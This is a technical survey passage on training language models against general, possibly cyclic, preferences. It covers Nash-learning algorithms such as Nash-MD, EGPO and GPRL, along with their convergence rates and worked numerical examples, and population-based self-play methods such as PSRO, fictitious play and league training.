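The DPO loss treats the better response as certain to win, so it approximates the DNO loss only if the target is close to 1. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, an independent re-implementation, point out that the target cannot exceed 0.73, the logistic function of 1, because win rates differ by at most 1. Rosset and colleagues address this by multiplying the win rates and the KL coefficient by the same constant, which leaves the ideal update unchanged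 but requires more data. They keep only wide-margin pairs so that the constant can stay moderate. Tsai and colleagues object that a wide gap on a 0 to 6 rating scale need not mean a wide gap in win rates. They also note that the teacher's response always comes last in the judge's list, so any position bias affects it.

The ratings raise a larger doubt about whether this version still plays the preference game. A single rating per response can stand in for w_t(y), which is also a single number, but only if the rating changes as the policy, and therefore the opponent, changes. If the judge applied a fixed rubric, a response would get the same rating in every round, and the algorithm would be maximizing an ordinary reward. The judge rates the responses to a prompt side by side, so its ratings may be partly relative. In one run by Tsai and colleagues, the teacher's average rating fell from 4.86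 to 4.26 over three rounds, although its responses were fixed in advance. Each round used different prompts, so the drop could have come from relative scoring or from harder prompts.

### General Preference Optimization

Zhang and colleagues use their General Preference Model in a training method called General Preference Optimization (GPO). GPO follows SPPO but replaces each win rate with the model's score, which is the log-odds of winning. A response's target is its average score against the K samples, multiplied by the step size. GPO sets the normalizer's logarithm to 0 because average scores are close to 0 once the policy is near equilibrium. This is less accurate early in training because scores vary more.

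Using log-odds instead of win rates makes the policy updates larger. In the running example, the average log-odds are −0.60, 0.15 and 0.45, so an exact first update with step size 1 moves the policy to 0.17, 0.35 and 0.48, compared with 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36 using win rates.

Using log-odds as the payoff also changes which equilibrium the method approaches. Zhang and colleagues prove that, assuming realizability and bounded scores, the average policy approaches the equilibrium of the log-odds game at a rate of 1/√T. In the example, this is the mix from the third section, about 0.25 a, 0.64 b and 0.12 c. It is not a von Neumann winner by the usual measure, because a beats it 51.7% of the time, though the difference is small here.

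A developer can convert the General Preference Model's scores to probabilities with the logistic function and use them in SPPO, which then targets the von Neumann winner under the preferences the model predicts.

### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

GPO adds up the scores from the model's planes before training starts, so the policy sees only a total. General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), from Umer and colleagues, keeps the planes separate until the last step. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. For a group of eight responses, GPRL works as follows:

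1. In each plane, it averages a response's score against the seven others.
2. It subtracts the group's mean for that plane and divides by the group's standard deviation, so every plane has the same spread.
3. It multiplies each result by the plane's scale λ and adds them up. The total is the response's "advantage".
4. It raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. It limits the size of each change and adds a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy.

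Step 1 is self-play because the other responses come from a very recent version of the same policy. Step 2 is new. It prevents a plane with large scores from outweighing the others, which is meant to stop the policy from gaining reward by exaggerating one quality, such as length.

Normalizing each plane separately also means that training can discourage a response the preference model favours. Suppose two planes have equal weights, and the group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first and 0.05 in the second. A response that scores 0.5 above average in the first plane and 0.1 below average in the second is 0.4 above average in total, so the preference model favours it over the group. But its normalized advantage is 0.5/0.5 − 0.1/0.05 = −1, so training makes it less likely. GPRL therefore does not generally stay at an equilibrium of the preference model's game, and Umer and colleagues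 do not prove that it converges to one.

Their main theoretical claim is that GPRL can reject a policy that improves in one plane and gets worse in all the others, whereas a scalar reward that ranks this policy higher must favour it. GPRL rejects the policy when the weighted losses in the other planes exceed the weighted gain in the first. This only means that the total is lower, and a weighted sum of several ordinary rewards would reject the policy under the same condition. They also describe the one-plane version as using a Bradley-Terry-style reward. However, one plane can already represent a cycle, and a response's score in step 1 depends on the other responses in its group, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward does not depend on them.

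GPRL adds a controller that detects over-reliance on one plane. It records each plane's share of the variance in scores at the start of training and uses a KL divergence to measure how far the shares have moved since. When the divergence exceeds 0.2, the controller lowers the weights of planes whose share has grown, raises the others, and strengthens the KL penalty. When the divergence falls back below 0.2, the weights gradually return to normal.

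This treats the initial shares as healthy, so it can also resist a legitimate shift. It is also unclear how often the controller acts. In runs without it, the divergence after three epochs was 0.18 with a small preference model and 0.11 with a larger one. Both are below the threshold, so the controller would have acted only if the divergence had peaked higher earlier. Umer and colleagues give no convergence guarantee for the controller and warn that poor settings could make it oscillate.

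## Algorithms whose final policy converges

Deploying the average policy from self-play means storing every version of the model, and seventy versions of a model with 8 billion parameters occupy about 1.1 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Researchers therefore look for algorithms with last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy approaches the target. Most of them add a KL penalty to the game. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy and counteracts the outward drift of the multiplicative update.

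### The regularized equilibrium

In the KL-regularized game, the first player chooses π, the second chooses π', and the first player's payoff is

P(π beats π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

At equilibrium both players use the same policy π*, which satisfies

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w(y)/τ) / Z

where w(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π* itself. This is the solution for a fixed opponent from the section on win rates, with π* as its own opponent. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that most algorithms in this family are trying to solve this one equation.

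Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique, whereas the original game can have several. Uniqueness follows from the equation. If π and π' both satisfy it, we can take the logarithm of each version, subtract one from the other, multiply by π(y) − π'(y) and sum over y. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ π') + KL(π' ‖ π). The right side becomes 1/τ times the payoff of π − π' against itself, which is zero because margins are antisymmetric. Both divergences are therefore zero, so the policies are the same.

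The regularized equilibrium is not a von Neumann winner. In the running example (a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with 0.7, c beats a with 0.9), a uniform reference policy gives:

| Penalty weight τ | a | b | c | Win rate of the strongest single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 35% | 35% | 55% (c) |
| 0.1 | 20% | 52% | 28% | 54% (b) |
| 0.01 | 27% | 58% | 15% | 50.4% (b) |
| None (von Neumann winner) | 28.6% | 57.1% | 14.3% | 50% |

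Any response y beats the regularized equilibrium with probability at most 1/2 + τ log(1/π_ref(y)). If the reference policy produces y once in a thousand samples and τ is 0.01, y wins at most 57% of the time. But a particular 100-token response may have a reference probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰. With the same τ, the bound is then above 1, so the response could win every comparison.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent, a family of algorithms that improve a policy while penalizing its distance from the previous one. With step size η, one step works as follows:

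1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy geometrically, so that the mix gives y a probability proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. For each response, find its win rate w(y) against the mix.
3. Multiply the mix's probability for y by exp(η w(y)), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In the previous section, self-play reached a policy of 61% a, 30% b and 9% c after 60 updates. With τ = 0.1 and η = 1, the geometric mix of this policy with a uniform reference is 59%, 31% and 10%. The win rates against this mix are 49% for a, 46% for b and 67% for c, so the new policy is 58%, 30% and 12%. The multiplicative update would have kept a at 61%.

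Let D_t be the KL divergence of π_t from the regularized equilibrium, KL(π* ‖ π_t). The main theorem rests on one inequality:

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ) D_t + 2η²

The first term is the pull of the reference policy, which removes a share ητ of the distance at every step. The second term limits the outward drift. The drift shrinks with the square of the step size and the pull only in proportion to it, so the pull wins if the steps are small enough. With the step size at 2/(τ(t+2)), induction on the inequality gives

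D_T ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1))

For τ = 0.1 the right side is 800/(T+1), so guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps. For τ = 0.01 it takes about 800,000. A divergence of 0.1 still allows the probability of a set of responses to be off by as much as 22 percentage points.

The guarantee is also weak early in training. If training starts at the reference policy, the initial divergence is at most 1/(2τ), which is 5 for τ = 0.1, and the bound falls below 5 only after about 160 steps. However, the bound does not depend on the number of possible responses, unlike those in several of the later results.

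The shrinking step size matters because Nash-MD plays against the mix rather than the current policy. With a constant step size, it converges to a policy slightly different from the regularized equilibrium. In the running example with η = 1 and τ = 0.1, it converges to 18.5% a, 52.9% b and 28.6% c, while the equilibrium is 19.8%, 52.1% and 28.1%.

The geometric mix is hard to sample from with language models. Each token requires the probabilities of both networks, and mixing token by token doesn't give the same distribution as mixing the probabilities of whole responses. Munos and colleagues' neural version, Nash-MD-PG, samples opponent responses from an approximation of the mix and trains the policy against them with ordinary policy gradients. A second version, Nash-EMA-PG, avoids the mix by using an opponent whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters.

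### Online mirror descent and online IPO

Online mirror descent differs from Nash-MD only in measuring win rates against the current policy; both start each update from the geometric mix. Its fixed point is therefore exactly the regularized equilibrium for any constant step size, but the guarantee that it converges there is weaker. The standard theory guarantees convergence only for the average policy. Munos and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Shani and colleagues that the last policy of the same update converges too, at a speed that depends on the smallest probability the reference policy gives to any response it can produce, which is minuscule for a language model.

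In a linear approximation near the equilibrium of the running example, online mirror descent spirals inward if the step size η is below about 1.7 for τ = 0.01, or below about 0.17 for τ = 0.001. With larger steps it spirals outward, as the multiplicative update does.

Online Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, turns this into a loss that is easy to train. It draws both responses from the current policy at every step, whereas the original IPO uses logged pairs. For a pair y and y', the loss pushes log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y')) towards a target that averages (P(y beats y') − 1/2)/τ. Let w(y) be the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. When the errors for each response average to zero, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals w(y)/τ plus a constant, which is the equation for the regularized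 equilibrium.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that each sample's gradient is, up to scaling and clipping, that of self-play policy gradient with groups of two responses. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, show that for a tabular policy, which unlike a neural network has a separate parameter for every response, a gradient step is exactly a step of online mirror descent. This holds when the pairs come uniformly from all responses and a third response, the opponent, comes from the current policy.

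### Later methods and their rates

Zhou and colleagues compare the convergence guarantees of several later algorithms. Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO), which can fail to explore (see the section on bandits), is a small modification of online mirror descent. Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) builds on magnetic mirror descent, which pulls the current policy toward a reference policy.

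Their own method, Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO), begins each update with a trial step based on the win rates against the current policy. It then measures the win rates against the trial policy, returns to the starting point, and takes the real step using these new win rates. The learner thus responds to where its opponent is about to be, so near the equilibrium the policy drifts inward instead of outward.

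| Method | Target | Rate for the final policy | Main assumptions | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Regularized equilibrium | 1/T | Tabular policy, exact updates | Samples from the geometric mix, and an inner optimization |
| INPO | Regularized equilibrium | 1/T | Policy stays near the reference throughout training | An inner optimization on the policy's own pairs |
| MPO | Regularized equilibrium, and the original one eventually | (1 + ητ)^(−T) | Tabular policy | An inner optimization |
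| EGPO | Regularized equilibrium, or the original one if τ is small | (1 − ητ)^T | Tabular policy, η below about 1/(2n) for n responses | Two gradient updates |
| Nash Prox | Regularized equilibrium | 1/T for one prompt, 1/√T for many | Smooth parameters, no stalling at bad policies | One gradient update, with a third model in memory |

The rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, and the last row is for a version of Nash Prox with separate inner loops. Zhou and colleagues point out that the assumption behind INPO's rate has not been verified and is not easy to satisfy.

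MPO and EGPO have exponential rates, which are much faster than 1/T, but EGPO's limit on the step size weakens its guarantee when there are many responses. With three responses and τ = 0.1, its bound guarantees that the divergence falls from 5 to 0.1 in about 280 steps. With 1,000 responses it needs about 78,000 steps, ten times as many as Nash-MD. For a target of 0.001 with the same 1,000 responses, EGPO has the better guarantee, at about 170,000 steps against 800,000 for Nash-MD. The prescribed step size is unusable for a language model because the number of possible responses is astronomical. Zhou and colleagues also found in exact simulations that online mirror descent did about as well as EGPO when τ was large, so the proofs probably understate how well online mirror descent performs.

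EGPO's bound allows for noisy win rates. The convergence rate stays the same, but the divergence from the equilibrium levels off at an amount proportional to the noise variance.

### Reaching the von Neumann winner

Zhou and colleagues also prove that EGPO can reach any duality gap ε in the original game. To do so, a developer uses a uniform reference policy and sets τ to ε/(4 log n). The number of steps grows in proportion to 1/ε and 1/η, so it again depends on the number of responses. With the previous section's estimate of 5,800 for log n, a gap of 0.1 needs a τ of about 0.000004. At that τ, Nash-MD's theorem would require about 4 trillion steps to reduce the divergence to 0.1.

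Another option is to keep τ moderate and update the reference policy. COMAL, a 2024 method that Tiapkin and colleagues describe, solves a regularized game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. The policy approaches the von Neumann winner but loses the protection of staying near a trusted model.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) avoids the penalty with a reduction called A2L. It takes any learning algorithm whose average policy converges and has each player play that average. The learning algorithm still needs each response's win rate against the opponent's latest unaveraged policy, which nobody plays. Because payoffs are linear, the player can calculate these rates from the rates against the opponent's averages. In round 2, for example, the rates against the average are the mean of the rates against the opponent's first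 and second policies, so doubling them and subtracting the round 1 rates gives the rates against the second policy.

Applying this to the optimistic multiplicative update gives a duality gap of at most 4 log n / T after every step T. With log n at 5,800, a gap of 0.1 takes 232,000 steps, compared with 37 million for the basic multiplicative update in the previous section. Cai and colleagues stress that the bound holds at every step because a guarantee for the last step alone is easy to obtain, since one could run any algorithm for T − 1 steps and output the average at step T. Methods that tune τ to a known number of steps guarantee only the last step.

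For language models, though, the reduction leaves most of the difficulty in place, because the average of several networks' probabilities is not itself a network. A developer would have to store the old models or train a new one to imitate the average. Recovering the unseen win rates also multiplies any measurement error by t. When players see only the outcomes of single comparisons, the proven rate falls to T^(−1/5). The reduction also does not work for the KL-regularized game, because its payoffs are not linear.

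### Results for parameterized policies

Nearly all these theorems concern tabular policies. In a neural network, changing the probability of one response changes others, and the training objective is no longer concave in the parameters. In this section, only Tiapkin and colleagues analyze parameterized policies directly.

They first study self-play policy gradient, which is online IPO. Their theorem requires small parameter changes to cause only small policy changes. It also requires the gradient to be large whenever some opponent can exploit the policy, so that training cannot stall at a bad one. The penalty strength τ must also be large enough relative to constants of the parameterization, because each update changes the opponent as well as the policy, and a strong penalty keeps the best reply from moving too far. They say it is unclear whether the condition on τ is necessary, but in their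 small experiments with a weak penalty, self-play did not improve steadily.

They fix this with the proximal point method, which adds a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. An outer loop fixes that version, an inner loop runs self-play on the more strongly regularized game, and the result becomes the next fixed version. The second penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing, so the method still targets the regularized equilibrium for the original τ. The theorem then needs no lower limit on τ. If the second penalty is ten times as strong as the first, as in their synthetic tests, each outer step divides the divergence by at least 1.05 when the inner game is solved exactly, so about 80 outer steps are enough to cut it by a factor of 50.

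The number of comparisons needed to reach error ε grows as 1/ε² for a tabular policy with one prompt and as 1/ε⁴ in the general case with many prompts, where halving ε takes 16 times as much data. In the general case, there is also a remaining error that depends on how well the network can represent the needed updates. Tiapkin and colleagues verify their conditions for tabular policies and for a class of parameterizations with well-behaved gradients, but not for transformers, the networks behind language models.

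Nash Prox, the version Tiapkin and colleagues use on language models, replaces the outer loop with a target network whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's. The theorems do not cover this change, but it takes little compute. They left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model experiments because they estimated that the existing implementations would need about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, mainly for sampling from the geometric mix in Nash-MD and for repeatedly moving the optimizer's state in and out of memory in EGPO.

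### A Markov chain instead of a game

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* uses repeated revision instead of an equilibrium. It starts with a response x from the reference policy and repeatedly replaces x with a response y drawn with probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(U(x, y)), where U(x, y) is large if raters prefer y to x. The distribution of responses converges geometrically to a unique limit.

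The speed of convergence depends on how closely a reward model can fit the preferences. Such a model approximates U(x, y) by a sum g(x) + f(y), and ‖U‖⊕ denotes the smallest possible worst-case error of this approximation. Each step multiplies the distance to the limit by at most min(1 − exp(−2‖U‖⊕), ‖U‖⊕). If the preferences have no cyclic part, a reward model fits U exactly, so ‖U‖⊕ is zero and the process finishes in one step.

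The same quantity gives a new convergence rate for mirror descent on the regularized game, where U is (P(y beats x) − 1/2)/τ. In each step the opponent plays its best reply under the KL penalty, and the policy then updates against that reply. With a step size of 1/‖U‖⊕², the final policy's divergence from the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + 1/‖U‖⊕² per step.

In the running example, the cyclic part of each half-margin is 0.7/3, so ‖U‖⊕ is 0.233/τ. For τ = 0.1 that is 2.33, and the divergence falls from 5 to 0.1 in 24 steps. ‖U‖⊕ cannot exceed 1/(2τ), so at τ = 0.1, 100 steps are enough for any preferences and any number of responses, compared with the 8,000 that Nash-MD's theorem requires. However, the update still uses a geometric mix of two policies, and setting the step size requires an estimate of ‖U‖⊕. If ‖U‖⊕ is below 1, which in the example means τ above 0.233, the update converges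 without the mix.

The Markov chain's limit and the regularized equilibrium are nearly the same when ‖U‖⊕ is small, but they differ when cycles are strong. In the running example at τ = 0.1, the chain settles at 28% a, 39% b and 33% c, while the equilibrium is 20%, 52% and 28%. The chain has no guarantee against the strongest opponent. Its advantage is that a user can keep asking for a better response than the current one. In the even cycle of three raters, a rater who samples from the equilibrium needs three tries on average to get a favourite response. If each new response is the one that most raters prefer to the previous one, the rater needs two tries on average.

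### Regularizers other than KL

The geometric mix in Nash-MD comes directly from the KL penalty, so the method does not extend to other penalties. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty λR(π, π_ref) to the squared loss of Self-Play Preference Optimization, where R can be any of several measures of distance between the two policies. The usual KL divergence, which Tang and colleagues call reverse KL, mostly penalizes producing responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. Forward KL, which swaps the two policies, mostly penalizes dropping responses that the reference policy does produce.

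Tang and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to the equilibrium of the regularized game. The proof requires η to be no larger than τ and R to be at least as strongly curved as the divergence that limits each step. If that divergence is the usual KL, as in their implementation, reverse KL meets the curvature condition exactly. Forward KL fails it when the policy has raised two responses above their reference probabilities, because it is then too flat in the direction that shifts probability between them. The proof therefore does not cover every regularizer they tested.

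Horwitz and colleagues keep the KL penalty but change the payoff from a response's average win rate to a risk measure, which can give more weight to bad outcomes so that a response with occasional heavy losses scores lower than a consistent one. Self-play with one policy still works. Their proof that the final policy converges requires τ to exceed twice a constant that depends on the risk measure.

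### Computing the equilibrium at inference time

A developer who can sample from a model but not retrain it can solve a small game for each prompt. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) presents two methods for this. Best-of-Nash draws N responses from the reference policy, uses a preference model to compare every pair, finds the von Neumann winner of the table of comparisons by linear programming, and samples the answer from that mixture. Nash Mirror Descent replaces the linear program with repeated self-play updates on the N probabilities. It returns the average policy over all updates, which takes very little memory to store because each policy is a list of N numbers.

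In the running example, Best-of-Nash with four samples from a uniform reference produces a 31% of the time, b 44% and c 25%. Response c beats this policy 54% of the time. The policy is not the von Neumann winner because one or two of the responses are often missing from the sample. With 16 samples, the chance that any response is missing is 0.5%, and the policy is almost exactly the von Neumann winner.

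Hosseini and colleagues prove that Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3εC if N is at least 4C log(2/ε), where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy and C is 1 divided by the probability of the rarest response. They also show that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. When a reward explains the preferences, covering the target policy is enough, as with logged data, and the best possible error grows only with the square root of the coverage coefficient.

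These conditions are hard to meet. With 100 equally likely responses, a guaranteed gap of 0.09 requires a preference model with an error of 0.0003 and about 3,500 samples, or 6 million pairs. In their main experiments, Hosseini and colleagues used 64 samples, or 2,016 pairs, and the win rate on text summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.5%. This win rate was against a fixed set of reference answers, so it shows that the selected responses were better on average but doesn't measure how the policy does against its strongest opponent. The method also can't produce a good response that isn't among the samples.

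## Cycling in self-play training and the use of opponent populations

Researchers also use self-play to train agents for games such as Go, poker and StarCraft, where an agent's payoff is its margin over another agent. When agents beat one another in a cycle, training against the latest version can also cycle, as it does with cyclic preferences, so researchers often store a population of earlier agents to train against.

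### The disc game

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, isolate the problem in a toy example called the disc game. An agent is a point v = (v₁, v₂) in a disc centred on the origin, and its payoff against w is v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. The one-plane General Preference Model uses the same score but places every agent on the rim, where each beats those less than 180 degrees ahead of it counterclockwise. In the disc game, the agent at the centre ties with everyone and is the equilibrium.

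Suppose the disc has radius 1 and each generation of training moves the agent 60 degrees clockwise along the rim. Every generation then beats the one before it by sin 60°, or about 0.87. But the third generation after the original only ties with it, the fourth loses to it by 0.87, and the sixth is identical to it, so the agent has made no progress despite beating its predecessor six times in a row.

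Gradient training behaves this way. The payoff against w rises fastest in the direction (w₂, −w₁), which is at right angles to the line from the centre to w, so an agent training against a copy of itself never moves towards the equilibrium. Each step of size η multiplies its distance from the centre by √(1 + η²), so it spirals out to the rim, much as the multiplicative update drifts outward.

### Splitting a game into transitive and cyclic parts

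The section on preference models split a table of log-odds into a ranking part and a cyclic part. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any symmetric zero-sum game splits the same way, into a transitive game, whose payoffs are differences between ratings, and a cyclic game.

With margins as payoffs, the ratings in the running example are the average margins, −0.20 for a, 0.07 for b and 0.13 for c:

| | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
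|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.20 | −0.27 | 0.47 |
| b over c | 0.40 | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| c over a | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

In a purely transitive game, as with a Bradley-Terry reward, the same agent is best against every opponent, but the choice of opponent can still affect how fast an agent learns. Under the Elo rating formula used in chess, an agent wins almost every game against a much weaker opponent, so improving barely changes its results and the games provide almost no training signal. Self-play avoids this problem because the agent always faces an opponent of equal strength.

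In a purely cyclic game, an agent that improves against some opponents gets worse against others. If a, b and c are three styles of play and each new agent is the best reply to the last, then c replaces a, b replaces c, and a replaces b. Each replacement beats its predecessor at least 60% of the time, yet the third replacement is the original agent.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. Each round adds the policy that does best against an even mix of all earlier policies, so a new policy cannot succeed by beating only the latest one.

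In the running example, the method starts from a, adds c three times and then adds b eighteen times. After 99 policies, the mix is 28% a, 51% b and 21% c, and the strongest single response beats it 51.4% of the time. The von Neumann winner is 29% a, 57% b and 14% c. The method is slow because it weights all old policies equally, so it can only adjust the mix by adding more copies of the same three responses.

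### Policy Space Response Oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mix more carefully. Their algorithm, Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), repeats four steps:

1. Play matches between the policies in the population and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Compute a mix of the policies from the table.
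3. Train a new policy with reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mix.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

If the rule in step 2 puts all the weight on the latest policy, the algorithm produces the cycle of best replies above. Equal weights give fictitious play, and weights from the equilibrium of the table give double oracle, an older algorithm.

If the population in rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock, the best reply is paper. The equilibrium of the table for rock and paper always plays paper, so the next policy is scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, no reply beats it, and PSRO stops. In the running example, PSRO starts with a, adds c and then b, and solving the table gives exactly 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. PSRO needs three policies, while fictitious play is still slightly off after 99.

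Lanctot and colleagues note that the worst case requires adding every strategy in the game, as in rock-paper-scissors, but they cite evidence that the equilibria of many games use far fewer strategies. Growth also depends on the starting policy. If the first policy already plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, no policy beats it and the population never grows.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" also measures how much agents overfit to the opponents they train with. Pairs of agents trained together at laser tag, and each agent was then matched with a partner from another run that differed only in its random seed. Average reward fell by 34%, 63% and 72% on three maps. With a parallel version of PSRO, which trains a fixed number of policies at once and does not store the payoff table, it fell by 5.5%, 8% and 15%. In a small poker game,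 PSRO initially approached the equilibrium faster than a neural version of fictitious play but ended further from it, though PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents.

Filling the table takes a lot of computation, since 100 policies form 4,950 pairs and each pair needs many matches. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, avoid these matches by learning the new policy and the opponent's mix together. On two small poker games, they report a 50-fold speedup with about the same distance from equilibrium. More recent work, such as *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026), also aims to reduce this computation.

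### Training on strengths instead of weaknesses

PSRO stops adding agents once its population contains an equilibrium. In the disc game, three weak agents near the centre, spaced 120 degrees apart, are enough, because an even mix of them ties with everyone. An even mix of three agents spaced the same way on the rim also ties with everyone, but choosing the right one of them beats a predictable opponent by much more.

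Balduzzi and colleagues' variant, rectified PSRO, keeps improving such a population. Each policy in the equilibrium trains only against the policies it beats or ties with, weighted by their equilibrium probabilities. Rock trains against scissors, paper against rock, and scissors against paper, so all three move away from the centre. If each policy instead trained against the ones that beat it, rock would become more like scissors and paper more like rock, and the population would shrink towards the centre.

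Four methods, each given the same number of training calls, were tested on two games. One game was Colonel Blotto, in which players divide 10 coins among three areas and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Two populations were compared by having each play its best mix of its own policies. Rectified PSRO beat the other methods, the equilibrium and uniform versions of PSRO were about equal, and self-play came last. However, self-play was represented only by its final agent. When it could use every agent it had produced, it slightly beat the equilibrium and uniform versions on Blotto. The count of training calls also left out the computation needed to fill the payoff tables.

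In preference training, the guarantee against the strongest opponent matters more than a larger margin against weak ones, and the rectified version doesn't improve that guarantee once the population contains an equilibrium. It can also produce many narrow specialists, each exploiting one opponent's quirk.

### Leagues and Neural Population Learning

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, was trained in a league where agents played against a changing selection of past agents. The league also included "exploiter" agents, trained only to find weaknesses in particular current agents. Exploiters don't need to be robust, which makes them easier to train. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, used a simpler scheme: it played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions, favouring those from which it still had the most to learn.

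*NeuPL* (Neural Population Learning; Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) replaces the stored networks with one. The network takes a description of an opponent mix as an extra input and plays the policy trained to beat that mix. All the policies keep training together and share skills such as movement. The network also learns to predict the payoffs between policies, so the method does not need separate matches to fill the payoff table. A new policy gets its own training goal only after the policy before it has entered the equilibrium.

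NeuPL and PSRO each produced eight policies for a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around a map collecting items and must guess what the opponent is collecting. The NeuPL population beat the PSRO populations, including those with twice as much training, seemingly because its policies share skills. A network starting from scratch could not learn to beat a mix of four or seven advanced policies, but one that reused parts of the trained NeuPL network could.

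| Method | Stored | Opponents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Latest policy | Itself | May cycle |
| Fictitious play | Every policy | Any earlier policy, equally often | Many near-duplicate policies |
| PSRO | Every policy and a payoff table | Equilibrium of the table | A training run per policy, and matches for every pair |
| Rectified PSRO | Same as PSRO | Policies that the learner beats or ties with | Several training runs per round |
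| AlphaStar's league | Close to 1,000 agents | Past agents, or one exploiter's target | Training a very large population |
| NeuPL | One network and the opponent mixes | A separate mix for each policy | All policies share one network's capacity |

### Self-play schemes on repeated rock-paper-scissors

In *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020), Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues trained agents on ten-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. An agent could see the last three rounds, so it could exploit an opponent's habits. The researchers saved 100 versions of the agent from each training run and played every pair against each other 30 times.

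- With plain self-play, each version beat the one just before it, but versions alternately won and lost against older ones.
- With opponents drawn equally from the whole history, most versions beat most earlier ones.
- With opponents drawn only from the later half of the history, agents beat those opponents but lost to versions just outside that window.
- With PSRO, versions after the 37th lost to versions 20 to 26, and the losses grew with further training.

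These patterns come from a single run of each method, and with 30 matches per pair, the standard error is about nine percentage points. Hernandez and colleagues describe the runs as representative.

When each side could instead play its best mix of all its saved versions, the methods ended up about equal, and plain self-play was ahead early in training. Plain self-play had quickly found rock, paper and scissors as it cycled, and a mix of those three is an equilibrium. The versions from a cycling run can therefore be mixed into a good policy, like the average policy in the running example, even though the final version is easy to beat.

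PSRO was also sensitive to its settings. A new policy joined the population once it won a set share of its recent games. With a threshold of 75% over 30 games, the run produced 139 policies in 1 hour 38 minutes. At 60%, it produced 332 policies and took more than two days, and computing equilibria took up 95% of that time. At 85%, no new policy qualified, because the random starting policy was already close to an equilibrium.

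Similar forgetting occurs in richer games. In *ShuttleArena* (2026), a simulated badminton game, later agents usually beat earlier ones but could remain weak against an older style. Training kept improving the agents for longer when their opponents were drawn from a wider range of past versions.

### Cycles at middling skill

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that, in the games people enjoy, there are many cycles among players of middling skill and few among the best and worst. A plot of such a game, with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, would look like a spinning top.

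Czarnecki and colleagues support their case partly with a theorem about long cycles. Suppose players can use their early moves as a code to identify themselves while both a win and a loss are still possible. Each player can then look up the opponent in any table of prescribed results and deliberately win or lose to match it. If the moves can carry n bits, 2ⁿ strategies can reproduce any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all the strategies. In Go, this gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. These strategies are artificial, and Czarnecki and colleagues say humans are unlikely to play them, so the theorem does not show that ordinary players form cycles.

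Their experiments sampled about 1,000 agents per game, mostly search programs with different depths and random seeds, plus some designed to lose. They measured cycling with Nash clustering. The policies in the equilibrium form the first cluster, then removing them and solving the game again gives the next cluster, and so on. In the running example, a, b and c form one cluster. In the real games they tested, the largest clusters were at middling skill. Cluster size depends on how many agents the researchers sampled at each level, though, so part of this pattern could come from the sampling.

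They then trained populations of different sizes within these samples. Each step replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest agents in almost every real game. In the disc game, training cycled at every size, while in a game that followed Elo ratings exactly, one agent was enough. Training that begins with strong agents should need smaller populations, because it starts above the widest part of the spinning top.

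In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) collected over a billion human games from two chess websites and sampled 120,000 a month from the larger one. They grouped players into rating bands and treated each band as one strategy, whose payoff against another band was its average result across both colours. Cycles of three bands were most common, and Nash clusters were largest, at ratings between 1300 and 1700. Training on the resulting payoff table converged with populations of 50 or more.

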